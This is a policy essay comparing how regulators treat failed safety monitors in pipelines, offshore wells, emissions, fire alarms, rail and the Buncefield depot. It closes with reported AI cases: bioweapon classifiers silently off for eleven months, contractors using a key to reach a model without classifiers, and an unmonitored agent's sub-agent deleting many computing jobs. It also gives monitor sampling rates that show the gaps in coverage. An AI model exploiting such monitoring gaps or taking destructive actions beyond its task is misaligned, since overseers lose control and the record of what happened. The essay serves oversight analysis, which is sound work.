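In the third case, the owner must report even if almost sure that nothing has leaked. The owner then has seven days to investigate and confirm the suspected leak, for example by testing whether the tank and its pipes are tight (40 CFR 280.52, reproduced in J. J. Keller, 2022). It is reasonable to treat an overdue repair as a suspected leak, because the station has no working sensor to show otherwise.

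The power-surge exemption is easier to meet. The owner has to investigate the alarm and determine that it was a "non-release event", but does not have to repair anything or monitor the tank again. The exemption is also newer than the Code of Federal Regulations text archived in 2008, which excused a monitor's false alarm only if the monitor was defective and the owner fixed it and checked again.

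Some owners check for leaks by comparing the fuel they receive and sell with the amount in the tank. They do not have to report a monthly figure that suggests a leak if a second month of data does not confirm it. That exemption makes sense only if the owner may wait for the second month's data before reporting. During a 30-day wait, a leak of 0.2 gallons an hour would release 144 gallons.

All of these provisions apply only when there is a sign that something may have leaked. A sensor that fails silently gives no such sign, so its owner has no monitoring result to report under 280.50, even if the sensor stays broken for a year. The owner would be violating the separate duty to monitor the tank, but an inspector would have to discover the violation. The exemption for defective monitors therefore covers false alarms, which at least make someone look at the tank, but not silent failures, which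 are more dangerous.

### Five days to report a pipeline defect, or to repair it

Pipeline operators have to report certain "safety-related conditions" before they cause an accident. Congress ordered this in 1986 after a major pipeline accident in Kentucky. An employee had found badly corroded pipe and reported it within the company, but nobody acted promptly and the pipe later failed. Lawmakers apparently reasoned that officials might have stepped in if the company had been required to tell the government.

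The current list for oil and other hazardous liquids, in eCFR's *Annual, Accident, and Safety-Related Condition Reporting*, includes:

- corrosion that has left the pipe too thin for its maximum pressure;
- ground movement or physical damage that impairs the pipe;
- a malfunction or error that raises the pressure above 110 per cent of the maximum;
- a leak that constitutes an emergency;
- any condition that could lead to an imminent hazard and makes the operator shut the line or cut its pressure by at least 20 per cent.

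The report must arrive within five working days after the operator determines that the condition exists, and no more than ten working days after someone discovers it. The deadlines for most gas pipeline conditions, which FindLaw reproduces, are the same. In both industries, the operator usually need not report a condition that it has repaired to the applicable safety standards before the deadline. Most conditions more than 220 yards from any occupied building are also exempt, though not if they are under a busy road or, for liquids, could pollute a river or lake. A 2026 amendment to the filing rule for liquids, PHMSA's *Pipeline Safety*, made no substantive change. (PHMSA, the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration, is the federal pipeline regulator.)

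The two deadlines exist because a field crew may see a dent or a corroded patch without knowing whether it is bad enough to report. PHMSA's predecessor, the Research and Special Programs Administration (RSPA), first proposed a deadline of five days from discovery. Operators objected that engineers often had to analyse the damage first. RSPA agreed, but added the ten-day limit to restrict how long the analysis could take.

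This arrangement gives an operator more time for repairs if it is slower to judge the damage. Suppose a crew finds a dent on Monday 1 June 2026. If an engineer determines the same day that it impairs the pipe, the operator has until 8 June to repair it or report it. If the engineer takes until 10 June to reach the same conclusion, the operator has until 15 June, which is twice as many working days for the same dent.

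### Why RSPA excused prompt repairs

RSPA explained the exemption in the Federal Register (1988). The reports were meant to let the government intervene before a known hazard caused an accident, and no intervention was needed once the operator had removed the hazard. Congress had also wanted to avoid large numbers of routine reports. One large gas company said it had more than 5,000 leaks a year that needed prompt repair.

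Two commenters objected that a fault repaired quickly might still be a sign of defective materials, bad construction or poor maintenance elsewhere on the line. They wanted operators to report every condition. RSPA replied that the reports were mainly meant to get hazards corrected, that inspectors already checked repairs on routine visits, and that dropping the exemption would greatly increase the burden on the industry.

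The reply is fair but incomplete, because an inspector on a routine visit sees only one company's records. If two companies each replace the same type of faulty valve within a week, they may never learn of each other's problem, and the regulator may never learn of either one.

RSPA itself had accepted the commenters' reasoning for corrosion. It thought a corroded spot might point to a broader problem, so operators must report general corrosion even if they replace the pipe the next day. It later exempted only isolated pits on pipe with an effective coating and electrical protection against corrosion. eCFR's *Reporting safety-related conditions* includes a second exception, for gas transmission lines. Their operators must report every time the pressure exceeds the legal maximum plus the margin allowed for pressure-control devices, whether or not they have fixed the cause. If a faulty control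 valve causes a similar surge on an oil pipeline and the operator replaces the valve two days later, the operator need not report the condition.

RSPA first proposed that only permanent repairs would excuse an operator from reporting. One commenter warned that operators might rush permanent repairs to avoid a report and make the pipe less safe, and others said that a sound temporary repair removed the danger just as well. RSPA accepted temporary repairs that met its safety standards, but not venting a leak or lowering the pressure, because these reduce the hazard without removing its source. A compensatory measure therefore does not excuse a pipeline operator from reporting, although it sometimes excuses a reactor operator.

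### Losing the leak detection itself

Neither list includes the loss of a leak detection system. The closest item is the last one, which covers any condition that could lead to an imminent hazard and causes a shutdown or a large cut in pressure. Losing leak detection does not meet that description if the operator keeps pumping at full pressure. It probably doesn't if the operator shuts the line as a precaution either, because RSPA said in 1988 that it was interested in shutdowns made in response to a known unsafe condition, not those meant to avoid one. Requiring a report for the shutdown but not for continued pumping would penalise the more careful operator.

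Operators do have to maintain their leak detection. PocketLaw's *Leak detection* quotes 49 CFR 195.444, which requires most hazardous liquid pipelines to have an "effective system for detecting leaks". The operator must evaluate whether the system can protect people and the environment, and improve it if necessary. FindLaw's *Leak detection* lists what the evaluation must cover, including the line's length, the product it carries, how quickly the system detects a leak and how far away the nearest response staff are.

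Many pipelines use computational pipeline monitoring, software that looks for signs of leaks in measurements such as flow and pressure. For example, the software raises an alarm if more oil enters a section than leaves it and changes in pressure or temperature do not explain the difference. RSPA's *Pipeline Safety* (1998) required operators who use such software to follow an industry standard, API 1130. They must now follow the standard, known as API RP 1130, when they operate, maintain and test the software, keep records and train dispatchers. When PHMSA inspects an operator's integrity management, the programme for keeping pipes sound, it reviews how the operator judges whether its leak detection is adequate.

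A regulator who wants to know how often the monitoring software was down last year has to inspect the operator's records. Otherwise, the regulator learns of an outage only after a spill. An operator must file an accident report within 30 days of discovering a spill of five gallons or more, with an exception for small maintenance spills. On the form, the operator reports whether the line had a computational monitoring system and whether that system was operating and fully functional at the time.

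These answers are useful for studying accidents, but they cannot show how common outages are. Suppose operators lose their leak detection 1,000 times in a year and two of those outages coincide with spills. PHMSA would learn of only those two from the forms. If operators then halved the number of outages, the forms might still show two, or one, or none, so nobody could tell from them that outages had become less common.

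An outage can also delay the report of a spill. Operators must call the National Response Center, the federal hotline for spills, within an hour of "confirmed discovery" of a serious release. Without leak detection, an operator may not discover the release until someone sees or smells the oil.

### The alarms at Marshall, Michigan

The National Transportation Safety Board's investigation of a 2010 oil spill shows that working leak detection software is not enough if staff do not believe its alarms. At 17:58 on 25 July, an Enbridge pipeline ruptured near Marshall, Michigan, during the last stages of a planned shutdown. The software raised alarms in the company's control centre in Edmonton, Canada.

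The staff concluded that a gap in the column of oil had caused the alarms. Such a gap can form when the pressure in a pipeline falls and part of the oil turns to vapour, and the software is unreliable while the gap exists. The staff restarted the line twice to refill it, but the oil they pumped in was escaping through the rupture. The two restarts accounted for 81 per cent of the roughly 843,000 gallons spilled. More than 17 hours after the rupture, a worker from a local gas company telephoned to report oil on the ground.

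This case involved no repair exemption, and a duty to report outages would not have helped, because the software was running. But the staff made the same kind of judgement that a tank owner makes about a power surge. They attributed an alarm to a plausible harmless cause without checking whether the pipe was intact. False alarms are common enough to make this tempting. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 alarms are real. Someone who dismisses every alarm would be right 98 per cent of the time but miss all 20 leaks, while a follow-up test that finds 95 per cent of leaks would miss one. The tank rule requires further monitoring when the owner blames a defective sensor, and it would be safer if it required the same when the owner blames a power surge.

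### When an offshore rig loses its monitoring

On offshore wells, the operator must decide in advance which outages to report. The Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), which regulates offshore drilling in US waters, introduced a real-time monitoring requirement (30 CFR 250.724) in 2016 as part of its response to the 2010 Deepwater Horizon blowout. BSEE's *Real-Time Monitoring (RTM)* describes the aim as better safety and oversight. The rule covers higher-risk wells, such as those with a blowout preventer on the seabed, which is a stack of valves that can seal the well if oil or gas surges up it. The operator must continuously record and transmit data on the preventer's controls, the fluid circulating in the well and conditions at the bottom of the hole.

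BSEE's 2015 proposal required an operator who lost any real-time monitoring to notify the agency's district manager immediately, and the manager could require other measures until monitoring was restored. Under the final rule of 2016, the operator instead writes a plan, which must describe what the crew will do if monitoring fails and how the operator will notify BSEE of any "significant and/or prolonged" interruption.

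The 2019 revision kept that provision. It mainly removed the requirement that operators be able to monitor the data onshore with qualified staff. The separate rule for Arctic exploratory drilling, eCFR's *What are the real-time monitoring requirements for Arctic OCS exploratory drilling operations?*, still requires that capability, but it excuses unpreventable interruptions in transmission and does not require operators to report them. In August 2026 the Interior Department (2026) proposed changing the Arctic monitoring requirements too, to reduce "unnecessary burdens".

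BSEE (2019) gave similar reasons for the 2019 revision. Its fact sheet said that it had looked for provisions to revise to reduce the burden on industry while keeping operations safe, and stressed that it had not removed real-time monitoring. JPT, the journal of the Society of Petroleum Engineers, noted that the new requirements were less detailed.

Section 250.724 defines neither "significant" nor "prolonged". One operator could promise to call after an hour without data and another after a day, and both would have a protocol. The approach resembles the nuclear industry's reportable action levels, except that the NRC endorsed the guide those levels are based on. BSEE can see an offshore operator's plan on request, but the section does not require BSEE to approve it. The operator must still implement the plan, so one who promised to call after an hour and did not has broken the rule.

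BSEE is much stricter about the blowout preventer itself. Under 30 CFR 250.730(c), as given in eCFR, the operator must send written notice to BSEE and the manufacturer within 30 days of discovering and identifying any condition that prevents the equipment from meeting its specification. The operator must also start investigating the cause within 90 days of the failure and finish within another 120 days. The rule has no exemption for prompt repair, so the operator must report a failed seal even if the crew replaces it in an hour. A February 2026 proposal would allow 120 days to start the investigation, according to Harvard EELP's *Regulatory Tracker*.

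The preventer acts on the hazard rather than monitoring it, but the same rule could apply to monitors. Even a month later, the manufacturer and other operators can learn from a report that a part is failing. Under the pipeline exemption, that information goes unreported.

### Europe reports the urgent repairs

The European Union also rewrote its offshore rules after Deepwater Horizon. Implementing Regulation 1112/2014 covers the failure of "safety and environmental critical elements", the equipment that a platform relies on to prevent or limit a major accident. The operator must report the loss of such an element within ten working days of the event if the loss requires immediate remedial action. The reporting form lists detection systems, including those for fire and gas, among these elements.

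A US pipeline operator who fixes a dangerous defect at once usually has nothing to report, while a European platform operator has to report a failed gas detection system because it needed immediate repair. The European test is also vague. A platform may have hundreds of gas detectors, and losing one may not call for immediate action, so operators have to judge which failures are serious enough to report. But they must report a serious failure even if they repair it quickly.

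### Does the exemption work?

The repair exemption has a clear advantage over a fixed time limit because it rewards operators for prompt repair, which is what the regulator most wants. An operator who has already missed a 24-hour limit gains nothing more from hurrying. Under the exemption, a pipeline operator has a reason to keep working on the repair until the last day before the report is due. That incentive then ends, since a repair on day 11 needs a report just as one on day 60 does.

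A rule that exempts promptly repaired faults from reporting works best when the fault is visible, the repair is easy to verify and the cause is local, as with a dent from an excavator. It works less well for a leak detector that keeps failing, because each repair may restore the signal without removing the cause. If the detector fails every month and technicians restart it within the day, the rule will excuse all twelve failures in a year unless the regulator also counts them.

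One answer is to combine the exemption with a limit on how long the equipment may be out of order. A US hazardous-waste rule, 40 CFR 264.1065, does this for facilities that report on leaks every six months. According to FindLaw's copy of the rule, a facility can skip the report if it repaired its leaking valves, pumps and compressors as required and its pollution control device was never outside its design limits for more than 24 hours at a time. A device that failed for 23 hours every week would still meet this limit.

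Another option is to excuse only the urgent report and still require a later written one, which could also work for reactors. RSPA justified the exemption on the grounds that a repaired hazard needs no intervention, but that does not justify leaving the fault unrecorded. BSEE's experience suggests that operators can manage a fuller record. In 2017, according to BSEE, only 1.5 per cent of the blowout preventer failures they reported needed more than 120 days to investigate.

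Confidentiality may have made those operators more willing to report. In the system BSEE described in 2019, reports went to the Bureau of Transportation Statistics, which published combined figures and gave BSEE only the company's name, the date and a reference number for each report. One commenter feared that this would make reporting effectively voluntary. BSEE replied that operators had the same duty to report wherever the reports went, and that the companies reporting failures closely matched those doing the drilling. The current text requires operators to notify BSEE directly as well. This makes it easier to act on a single dangerous failure, but it may make operators more guarded about what they write.

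## Repeated short failures and limits on total downtime

A monitor that fails for 14 minutes in every hour never reaches the nuclear industry's 15-minute limit, but it is out of service 23 per cent of the time, or 85 days a year. An exemption for prompt repairs would also excuse each of these failures.

If a hazard persists, 85 days of downtime in 14-minute pieces is much less dangerous than a single 85-day outage, because the detector finds a leak that started while it was down after seven minutes on average instead of about six weeks. If hazards come and go within a few minutes, the short failures are nearly as bad as the long one, because the detector misses almost as many hazards. Frequent short failures may also be a sign that a longer one is coming, as they were at Buncefield, an English fuel depot that exploded in 2005.

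Some regulators therefore limit the total downtime over a period. Others make missing data more expensive as outages accumulate, or count the failures.

### Totals over a period

US air pollution rules total a monitor's downtime over six months. *Notification and record keeping* (eCFR, 40 CFR 60.7) requires plants that must monitor their emissions continuously to send the Environmental Protection Agency a summary giving monitor downtime as a percentage of operating time. If downtime reaches 5 per cent, the operator must also send a detailed report with the date and time of each outage and the repairs that followed. *Recordkeeping and reporting requirements* (eCFR, 40 CFR 63.10) sets the same 5 per cent threshold for hazardous air pollutants.

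Operators must still report downtime below 5 per cent, but in less detail. The agency receives the total and how much of it came from monitor faults, other equipment, calibration and unknown causes, and it can ask for the detailed report.

For a plant that runs continuously, 5 per cent of six months is about 219 hours. One outage of about nine days would reach that limit, as would about 940 outages of 14 minutes each. A plant that runs for only 500 hours in the period reaches 5 per cent after 25 hours of monitor downtime, which is sensible because there is less to monitor when the plant is idle.

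The total resets to zero every six months. If a monitor is off for the last 200 hours of June and the first 200 of July, the operator stays below 5 per cent in both periods, even though the monitor was off for almost 17 days in a row. A rolling window avoids this by counting downtime over the previous six months, whatever the date. Over the six months centred on that outage, the downtime fraction would be about 9 per cent.

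Fire codes use a much shorter window. According to the Minnesota Department of Health, the 2012 edition of NFPA 101, a widely used fire safety code, lets a required fire alarm be off for up to 4 hours in any 24. Beyond that, the building's managers must notify the authorities and either evacuate the building or post an approved fire watch, in which people patrol for signs of fire. *Notification/Fire Watch*, guidance from the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, explains that the hours are cumulative. It gives the example of sprinklers, which have a 10-hour limit. An 8-hour repair followed by a 3-hour repair that evening would exceed that limit.

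The table shows how three patterns of failure would fare under a 15-minute limit on single outages and under each of these totals, assuming the plant runs continuously.

| Pattern | Downtime fraction | Single outage over 15 minutes | More than 4 hours in 24 | 5% of six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 minutes every hour | 23% | No | Yes, within a day | Yes, after 39 days |
| 14 minutes every two hours | 12% | No | No | Yes, after 78 days |
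| One 10-hour outage | 0.2% | Yes | Yes | No |

A short window detects a long outage quickly but allows a lot of total downtime. A fire alarm that is off for just under 4 hours every day never exceeds the NFPA limit, yet it is off for about 60 days a year. A six-month window catches that pattern, but slowly, and it misses a bad day in an otherwise good half-year, so a regulator who wants to catch both problems needs both windows.

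Minnesota's own fire code sets no minimum duration. Managers must notify the local fire official immediately if a required fire protection system is out of service "for any length of time". They would therefore have to report the first of the 14-minute failures, but they would also make a great many calls about trivial ones, much like the calls the NRC received in the early 1980s.

### Missing data that become more expensive

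The US acid rain programme requires power plants to hold an allowance for each ton of sulphur dioxide they emit. When a plant's monitor fails, the operator has to estimate emissions during the outage. Under 40 CFR Part 75, the operator must assume higher emissions as the outage gets longer and as the monitor's record gets worse. Unreliable monitoring therefore costs the operator money without anyone having to decide that a particular outage was unacceptable.

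A monitor's availability is the share of the plant's last 8,760 operating hours, or one year of continuous running, for which it produced valid data. eCFR's *Determination of monitor data availability for standard missing data procedures* requires operators to recalculate this rolling figure for every hour of an outage. If a plant runs half the time, the window covers two calendar years, but it can never go back more than three. Hours covered by a certified backup monitor count as available, which gives operators a reason to install one.

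The rules for choosing a sulphur dioxide value are in section 75.33, eCFR's *Standard missing data procedures for SO2, NOX, and flow rate*:

- With availability of at least 95 per cent, the operator uses the average of the hour before and the hour after the outage. If the outage exceeds 24 hours, the operator uses the 90th percentile of the last 720 valid hours instead, unless the average is higher.
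- From 90 to 95 per cent, the rule is the same except that the limit is 8 hours and the percentile is the 95th.
- From 80 to 90 per cent, the operator uses the highest value of the last 720 valid hours, however short the outage.
- Below 80 per cent, the operator uses the maximum potential concentration, a worst-case figure for the plant.

Suppose a plant steadily emits 2 tons of sulphur dioxide an hour, at a concentration of 400 parts per million (ppm). Over the last 720 valid hours, the 90th percentile was 500 ppm, the 95th was 550 and the highest value was 700. The plant's maximum potential concentration is 1,500. The table compares a 6-hour outage with a 30-hour one.

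| Availability | Value used for 6 hours | Extra tons | Value used for 30 hours | Extra tons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 400 ppm | 0 | 500 ppm | 15 |
| 92% | 400 ppm | 0 | 550 ppm | 22.5 |
| 85% | 700 ppm | 9 | 700 ppm | 45 |
| 75% | 1,500 ppm | 33 | 1,500 ppm | 165 |

With a good monitor, the 6-hour outage costs nothing and the 30-hour outage costs 15 tons' worth of allowances. With a very poor monitor, even the 6-hour outage costs more than 30 tons' worth.

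Repeated short failures are penalized only once they lower availability far enough, which can take a long time. A monitor that starts with a perfect record and then fails for three hours every day drops below 90 per cent availability after 292 days. From then on, the operator has to use the 720-hour maximum for every missing hour. If the monitor fails for two hours a day, availability settles at about 91.7 per cent, and the operator is never penalized because no single outage exceeds 8 hours. The rule therefore allows more downtime than the 5 per cent test, provided that each outage is short.

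The most lenient tier has another weakness. If emissions rise to 900 ppm for six hours and the monitor is off for those hours, the operator of a reliable monitor reports 400 ppm. An operator who knew the rise was coming could gain by switching the monitor off. The monitor's availability would fall only if the operator did this often.

In the two worst tiers, operators can reduce the penalty by showing that the plant's equipment for removing sulphur dioxide worked properly throughout the outage. They may then use lower values based on controlled emissions. Other regulators give similar credit for compensatory measures, but theirs removes a duty to report instead of reducing a penalty.

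The method suits emissions because a ton of sulphur dioxide has a price and an overestimate does no physical harm. It is harder to apply to a leak detector, because the pessimistic assumption would be that the pipe is leaking whenever the detector is off, and acting on that assumption would mean shutting the plant down.

### Counting failures and grouping them by cause

Many American railway lines have positive train control, which can automatically stop a train that is about to pass a signal or take a curve too fast. Unlike a safety monitor, it acts on the hazard as well as detecting it, but it poses the same problem of frequent brief failures. Railways report how many times the system failed to initialise, cut out or malfunctioned, with subtotals by cause, according to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Quarterly Reports of Positive Train Control System Performance*.

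This duty used to be in 49 CFR 236.1029(h), which required a report twice a year. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Repealing a Redundant Reporting Requirement* (2025) removed that paragraph, effective 31 July 2025, because Congress had required the same report quarterly in 49 U.S.C. 20157(m). The agency could have reduced the frequency to twice a year but decided in 2024 to keep the quarterly reports.

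The repealed paragraph, reproduced by CustomsMobile, also required railways to summarise what they were doing to make failures less frequent, including any work on "systemic issues". This summary may be more useful than the count. A large railway will have more failures than a small one because it runs more trains, so a regulator needs a rate to compare them. But a railway that reported 40 failures from one type of onboard computer would have had to explain what it was doing about the computer.

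The European Union goes further for banks and other financial firms. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act requires them to report major computer incidents, and Delegated Regulation 2024/1772 sets the thresholds. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) points out that firms have to combine related incidents. Incidents that are too small to report individually count as one major incident if they recur within six months, have the same apparent root cause and together meet the criteria.

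Suppose a faulty software update takes down a bank's payment service six times in three months, for five hours each time. Gomez and colleagues list a duration of more than 24 hours as one of the criteria for a major incident. Each failure is much shorter than that, but together they last 30 hours. The bank has to report them as a single major incident if together they also meet the other criteria, but it would not have to if their causes were unrelated.

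Grouping incidents in this way can reveal problems that are not visible when each incident is reviewed alone. When Gomez and colleagues tested their reporting criteria on ten AI incidents, two qualified for escalation only after the criteria had combined many smaller harms. But someone has to identify the cause, and a firm that restarts a failed system without investigating may never learn that its last six failures had the same one.

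### The stuck gauge at Buncefield

The Buncefield depot in Hertfordshire was the fifth-largest fuel distribution site in Britain. Total ran part of the site for a joint venture with Chevron, including Tank 912, which could hold 6 million litres of petrol. A gauge measured the fuel level and displayed it in the control room, where three alarms, all dependent on the gauge, would sound as the tank approached its limit. An independent switch, set at a higher level, was supposed to sound another alarm and close the valves on the incoming pipelines.

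The gauge stuck 14 times between 31 August 2005, when the tank returned to service after maintenance, and the explosion on 11 December. The Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, British regulators' official 2011 account of the causes, reports that supervisors sometimes "stowed" the gauge, raising it to its highest position and letting it settle again, which usually freed it. At other times they called out the maintenance contractor, Motherwell Control Systems. Nobody found out why the gauge kept sticking.

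A worse problem was that the switch could not work if its test lever dropped. Technicians moved the lever to test the switch, and afterwards a padlock had to hold it in place. Motherwell's staff left the padlock off. They seem to have thought it was only there to prevent tampering.

The records of these failures were poor. The table combines the regulators' account with the history of the switch given in *Colour Quest Ltd & Ors v Total Downstream UK Plc & Ors* (2009), the High Court of Justice's judgment on who was liable for the damage.

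| Failure | Response | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Staff cannot test the old switch because of a broken cable, March to July 2003 | Apparently still broken in July | Alarm test sheet |
| The old switch does not work, April to June 2004 | The tank stays in use; a new switch arrives on 1 July | Staff knew by the first week of April |
| The gauge sticks 14 times, August to December 2005 | Stowing or a visit from the contractor | Supervisors logged some cases as faults; none reached the site's electronic defects log |
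| The new switch has no padlock after a service in November 2005 | None | None, because nobody realised |

The site had a system for recording defects, but supervisors did not use it consistently, especially when they could fix the symptom quickly. Shift handovers did not make up for the missing records. They were unpaid and lasted about 15 minutes, and the paperwork covered the state of one pipeline at the end of the shift, not the problems that had occurred during it. The operations manager did not know how often the gauge was failing. At least one supervisor had noticed, and asked for a backup switch because the gauge was becoming unreliable.

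On the evening of 10 December, Tank 912 began to receive petrol from a pipeline that another company controlled. The delivery was too large for the tank, so the supervisors would have to divert it to another during the night. At about 03:05 the gauge stuck again. The petrol passed the high alarm level at 03:29 and the next alarm level at 03:34, but neither alarm sounded. The supervisors did not notice that the reading had stopped changing. They had one screen for all the tanks, and the window for Tank 912 was at or near the back of a stack. The High Court of Justice concluded that they had been relying on the alarms to tell them when to change tanks. This was a habit at the site, where more than a fifth of fillings had set off a high-level alarm.

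The switch did not work either, and by 05:37 petrol was pouring from the roof vents. A cloud of vapour spread beyond the depot and exploded at 06:01. The explosion injured 43 people but killed nobody, largely because the neighbouring industrial estate was almost empty early on a Sunday morning. The fire burned for days, and damage claims exceeded £750 million. Courts convicted five companies and ordered them to pay almost £10 million in fines and costs, according to HSE's *Buncefield response*.

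### Which rule would have exposed the gauge?

The gauge's failures would probably not have exceeded a limit on total downtime. If the gauge had stayed stuck for an hour each time, it would have been down for 14 hours in 102 days, or 0.6 per cent of the time, far below the 5 per cent in the US emissions rules. Each failure would have had to last almost nine hours to reach 5 per cent. Because the failures came about once a week, they would not have added up to 4 hours in any one day either.

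The same limit would have caught the old switch, which was out of order for nearly half of the first six months of 2004. It would have missed the new one because nobody knew that the missing padlock had disabled it, so the operator could not have counted the downtime.

Missing-data substitution would also have been too lenient. With availability above 99 per cent and outages of about an hour, the operator would have filled each gap with the average of the readings on either side, without penalty. A worst-case rule that treated the tank as full whenever its gauge stuck would have made the supervisors stop filling it. That would have worked on the earlier occasions, when they noticed the gauge had stuck, but not on the last, when they didn't notice.

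A limit on the number of failures would have worked best. If the failures were evenly spaced, a rule requiring an investigation after three in 30 days would have applied by about 22 September, 11 weeks before the explosion. Quick fixes would not have hidden the pattern, because the rule would have counted every failure, however short. The Competent Authority similarly concluded that a few fairly simple indicators would have alerted management to the underlying problems.

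Quarterly totals like those of the railways would have been less effective. The report for July to September would have included only about four failures, and the next one would not have been due until after the explosion. Grouping by root cause might have failed altogether, because nobody had identified the cause. It is probably safer to group a monitor's failures by device and symptom and leave the cause to the investigation, because a supervisor can record that the gauge on Tank 912 stuck without knowing why.

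Counting the failures would have required better records than the defects log. Supervisors working 12-hour shifts and a lot of overtime had little reason to write up a fault they had already cleared. The gauging system's data were a better source because they would show a level staying flat while petrol flowed into a tank, whether or not anyone reported it. Part 75 similarly has the plant's data system calculate availability automatically.

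Automatic counts need a definition of a single failure. A loose connection might interrupt a signal 200 times in an hour, and counting each interruption as a failure would inflate the count. One solution is to treat an outage as over only when the monitor has worked for, say, an hour without interruption. The monitor that fails for 14 minutes in every hour would then have one continuous outage, and would cross the 15-minute limit in its second hour. One that fails for 14 minutes every two hours would still stay under the limit, so this rule would need to be used alongside a count or a total.

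### Do totals arrive too late?

The obvious objection to totals is that they are reported too late for anyone to respond to the outage. Suppose that from 1 January an opacity monitor, which measures how much light the smoke in a chimney blocks, fails for 14 minutes of every hour. It uses up its 5 per cent downtime allowance for the half-year by 9 February. But the report isn't due until 30 July, more than five months later, when the monitor has been unreliable for nearly seven months.

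Most of that delay comes from the reporting date, not from the use of a total. The operator already has to record each outage, so it could notify the regulator within a few days of reaching 5 per cent. The fire code requires a similarly prompt response. If a fire alarm system failed for 14 minutes in every hour, its total would pass 4 hours during the 18th failure, and the building would need a fire watch the same day.

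Even a late total is useful if something else deals with the immediate danger. When positive train control fails on a moving train, lower speed limits protect that train. Under eCFR's *PTC system use and failures*, a passenger train on a line with ordinary block signals must generally slow to 59 miles an hour or less, and most freight trains to 49. Someone must also tell the railway responsible for the line as soon as it is safe and practicable. The quarterly count helps the Federal Railroad Administration find out whether a railway's equipment is failing too often, and a delay of some weeks does little harm to that work.

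Buncefield needed both an alarm for a stuck gauge and a count of its repeated failures. Once the gauge had stuck on the last night, the supervisors had about two and a half hours to find out, and no report to a regulator would have helped them. An alarm for a level that stayed still while the tank was filling might have helped, and later versions of the gauging system could provide one. If someone had counted the failures in September, the site might have replaced the gauge before that night.

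## What AI laws require when a monitoring system fails

AI developers also rely on monitors that can fail without anyone noticing. At one company, filters meant to block help with biological weapons were off for eleven months on part of its traffic. Laws in California, New York and the European Union require developers to report certain incidents, but most of these requirements apply only when someone has been harmed, so developers seldom have to report a monitor failure by itself.

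### What AI monitors review

Some AI monitors screen conversations for misuse. They are usually classifiers, AI models that label text as harmful or harmless. Many can block a reply before the user sees it, which makes them more like the methane monitor that shuts down a mining machine than like a leak detector. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it runs classifiers on what users write and what its generally released models produce, to block activity such as malware development.

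A classifier that reads one request at a time can overlook misuse spread over many requests. Anthropic has caught several attacks on its customers only by looking across many requests, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary of the company's safety report. Partly for this reason, Anthropic plans to keep data from its most capable models for 30 days.

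Other monitors review AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by running code, changing files or using other tools. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) separates asynchronous monitoring, which reviews activity afterwards, from interventions that can block an action. The coverage of the asynchronous monitors inside the company depends on the type of activity. The blogger's summary gives these rates:

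| Internal activity | What the monitor reads | Share reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Output with extended reasoning, from common agent software | Output only | All |
| Other output with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
| High-impact actions by common coding agents | Prompt and output | 25% |
| Other use with signs of tool use | Prompt and output | 0.2% |
| Everything else | Prompt and output | 0.02%, inconsistently |

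A second stage filters out false alarms and passes about 50 sequences of agent activity a week to human researchers.

At 0.2 per cent coverage, a random sample would have a 1 in 500 chance of including a given harmful action. If an agent took 100 such actions, the chance of reviewing at least one would be about 18 per cent, and the monitor would still have to identify it as harmful. Yet this monitor could run all year with a downtime fraction of zero, so a count of outages would not reveal how little it reviews.

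Most of the public detail comes from Anthropic. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes that no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards. The disclosed gaps therefore don't show that Anthropic monitors its models worse than other companies do.

### Eleven months without a filter

Anthropic first deployed models with classifiers against biological weapons in May 2025. Until April 2026, the classifiers did not run on any traffic from the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges, about 400,000 a day. Outside vendors vetted these people, but many of the vendors had no screening that could stop even the less capable attackers Anthropic was worried about.

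The cause was a software setting meant only for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the logging of anything the classifiers would have flagged, so nobody saw a sudden drop in flags or a backlog of unreviewed cases that might have revealed the fault. The Buncefield failure was similar in that three alarms depended on one gauge and failed with it. The fault had existed since the classifiers were introduced, so these platforms had no earlier period of normal operation for comparison.

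Anthropic had kept the transcripts, so it could later review the messages that had gone unmonitored. The Next Web reports that the company ran a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, over every message people had sent during the gap and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and 378 came from red-teaming exercises, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses.

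A leak that starts and stops while a detector is off may leave no trace, but an AI company can review conversations later if it has stored them. A late review cannot block a dangerous answer, though, and its accuracy depends on how well the second classifier recognises such answers. Anthropic judged it very unlikely that the gap had raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. It also concluded that other undiscovered gaps of this kind were now more likely.

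The discovery also showed that the undetected monitor failure had made an earlier safety assessment too favourable. Anthropic published its first risk report in February 2026, while the classifiers were still off, and the report did not include the contractor platforms as a source of risk. The company has since raised its estimate of the risk at that time from "very low" to "low" for known chemical and biological weapons.

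An outside tip in April 2026 revealed a smaller failure on the same platforms. Some contractors had obtained a digital key that let them use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they could use Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the biological classifiers. Anthropic cut off access within 90 minutes of learning of it.

### Agents outside the monitors' coverage

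In another case, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic was not logging this employee's AI use, and its offline monitors did not cover it. The agent started several sub-agents, one of which deleted a large number of computing jobs. The company found out when people noticed the missing jobs.

Anthropic believes the sub-agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but cannot confirm this because there is no monitoring record. The blogger's summary does not give the incident's date or how long the employee's use had gone unmonitored. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the sub-agents from running as they did. When it published the report, its offline monitoring still did not cover every employee or all use of sensitive clusters.

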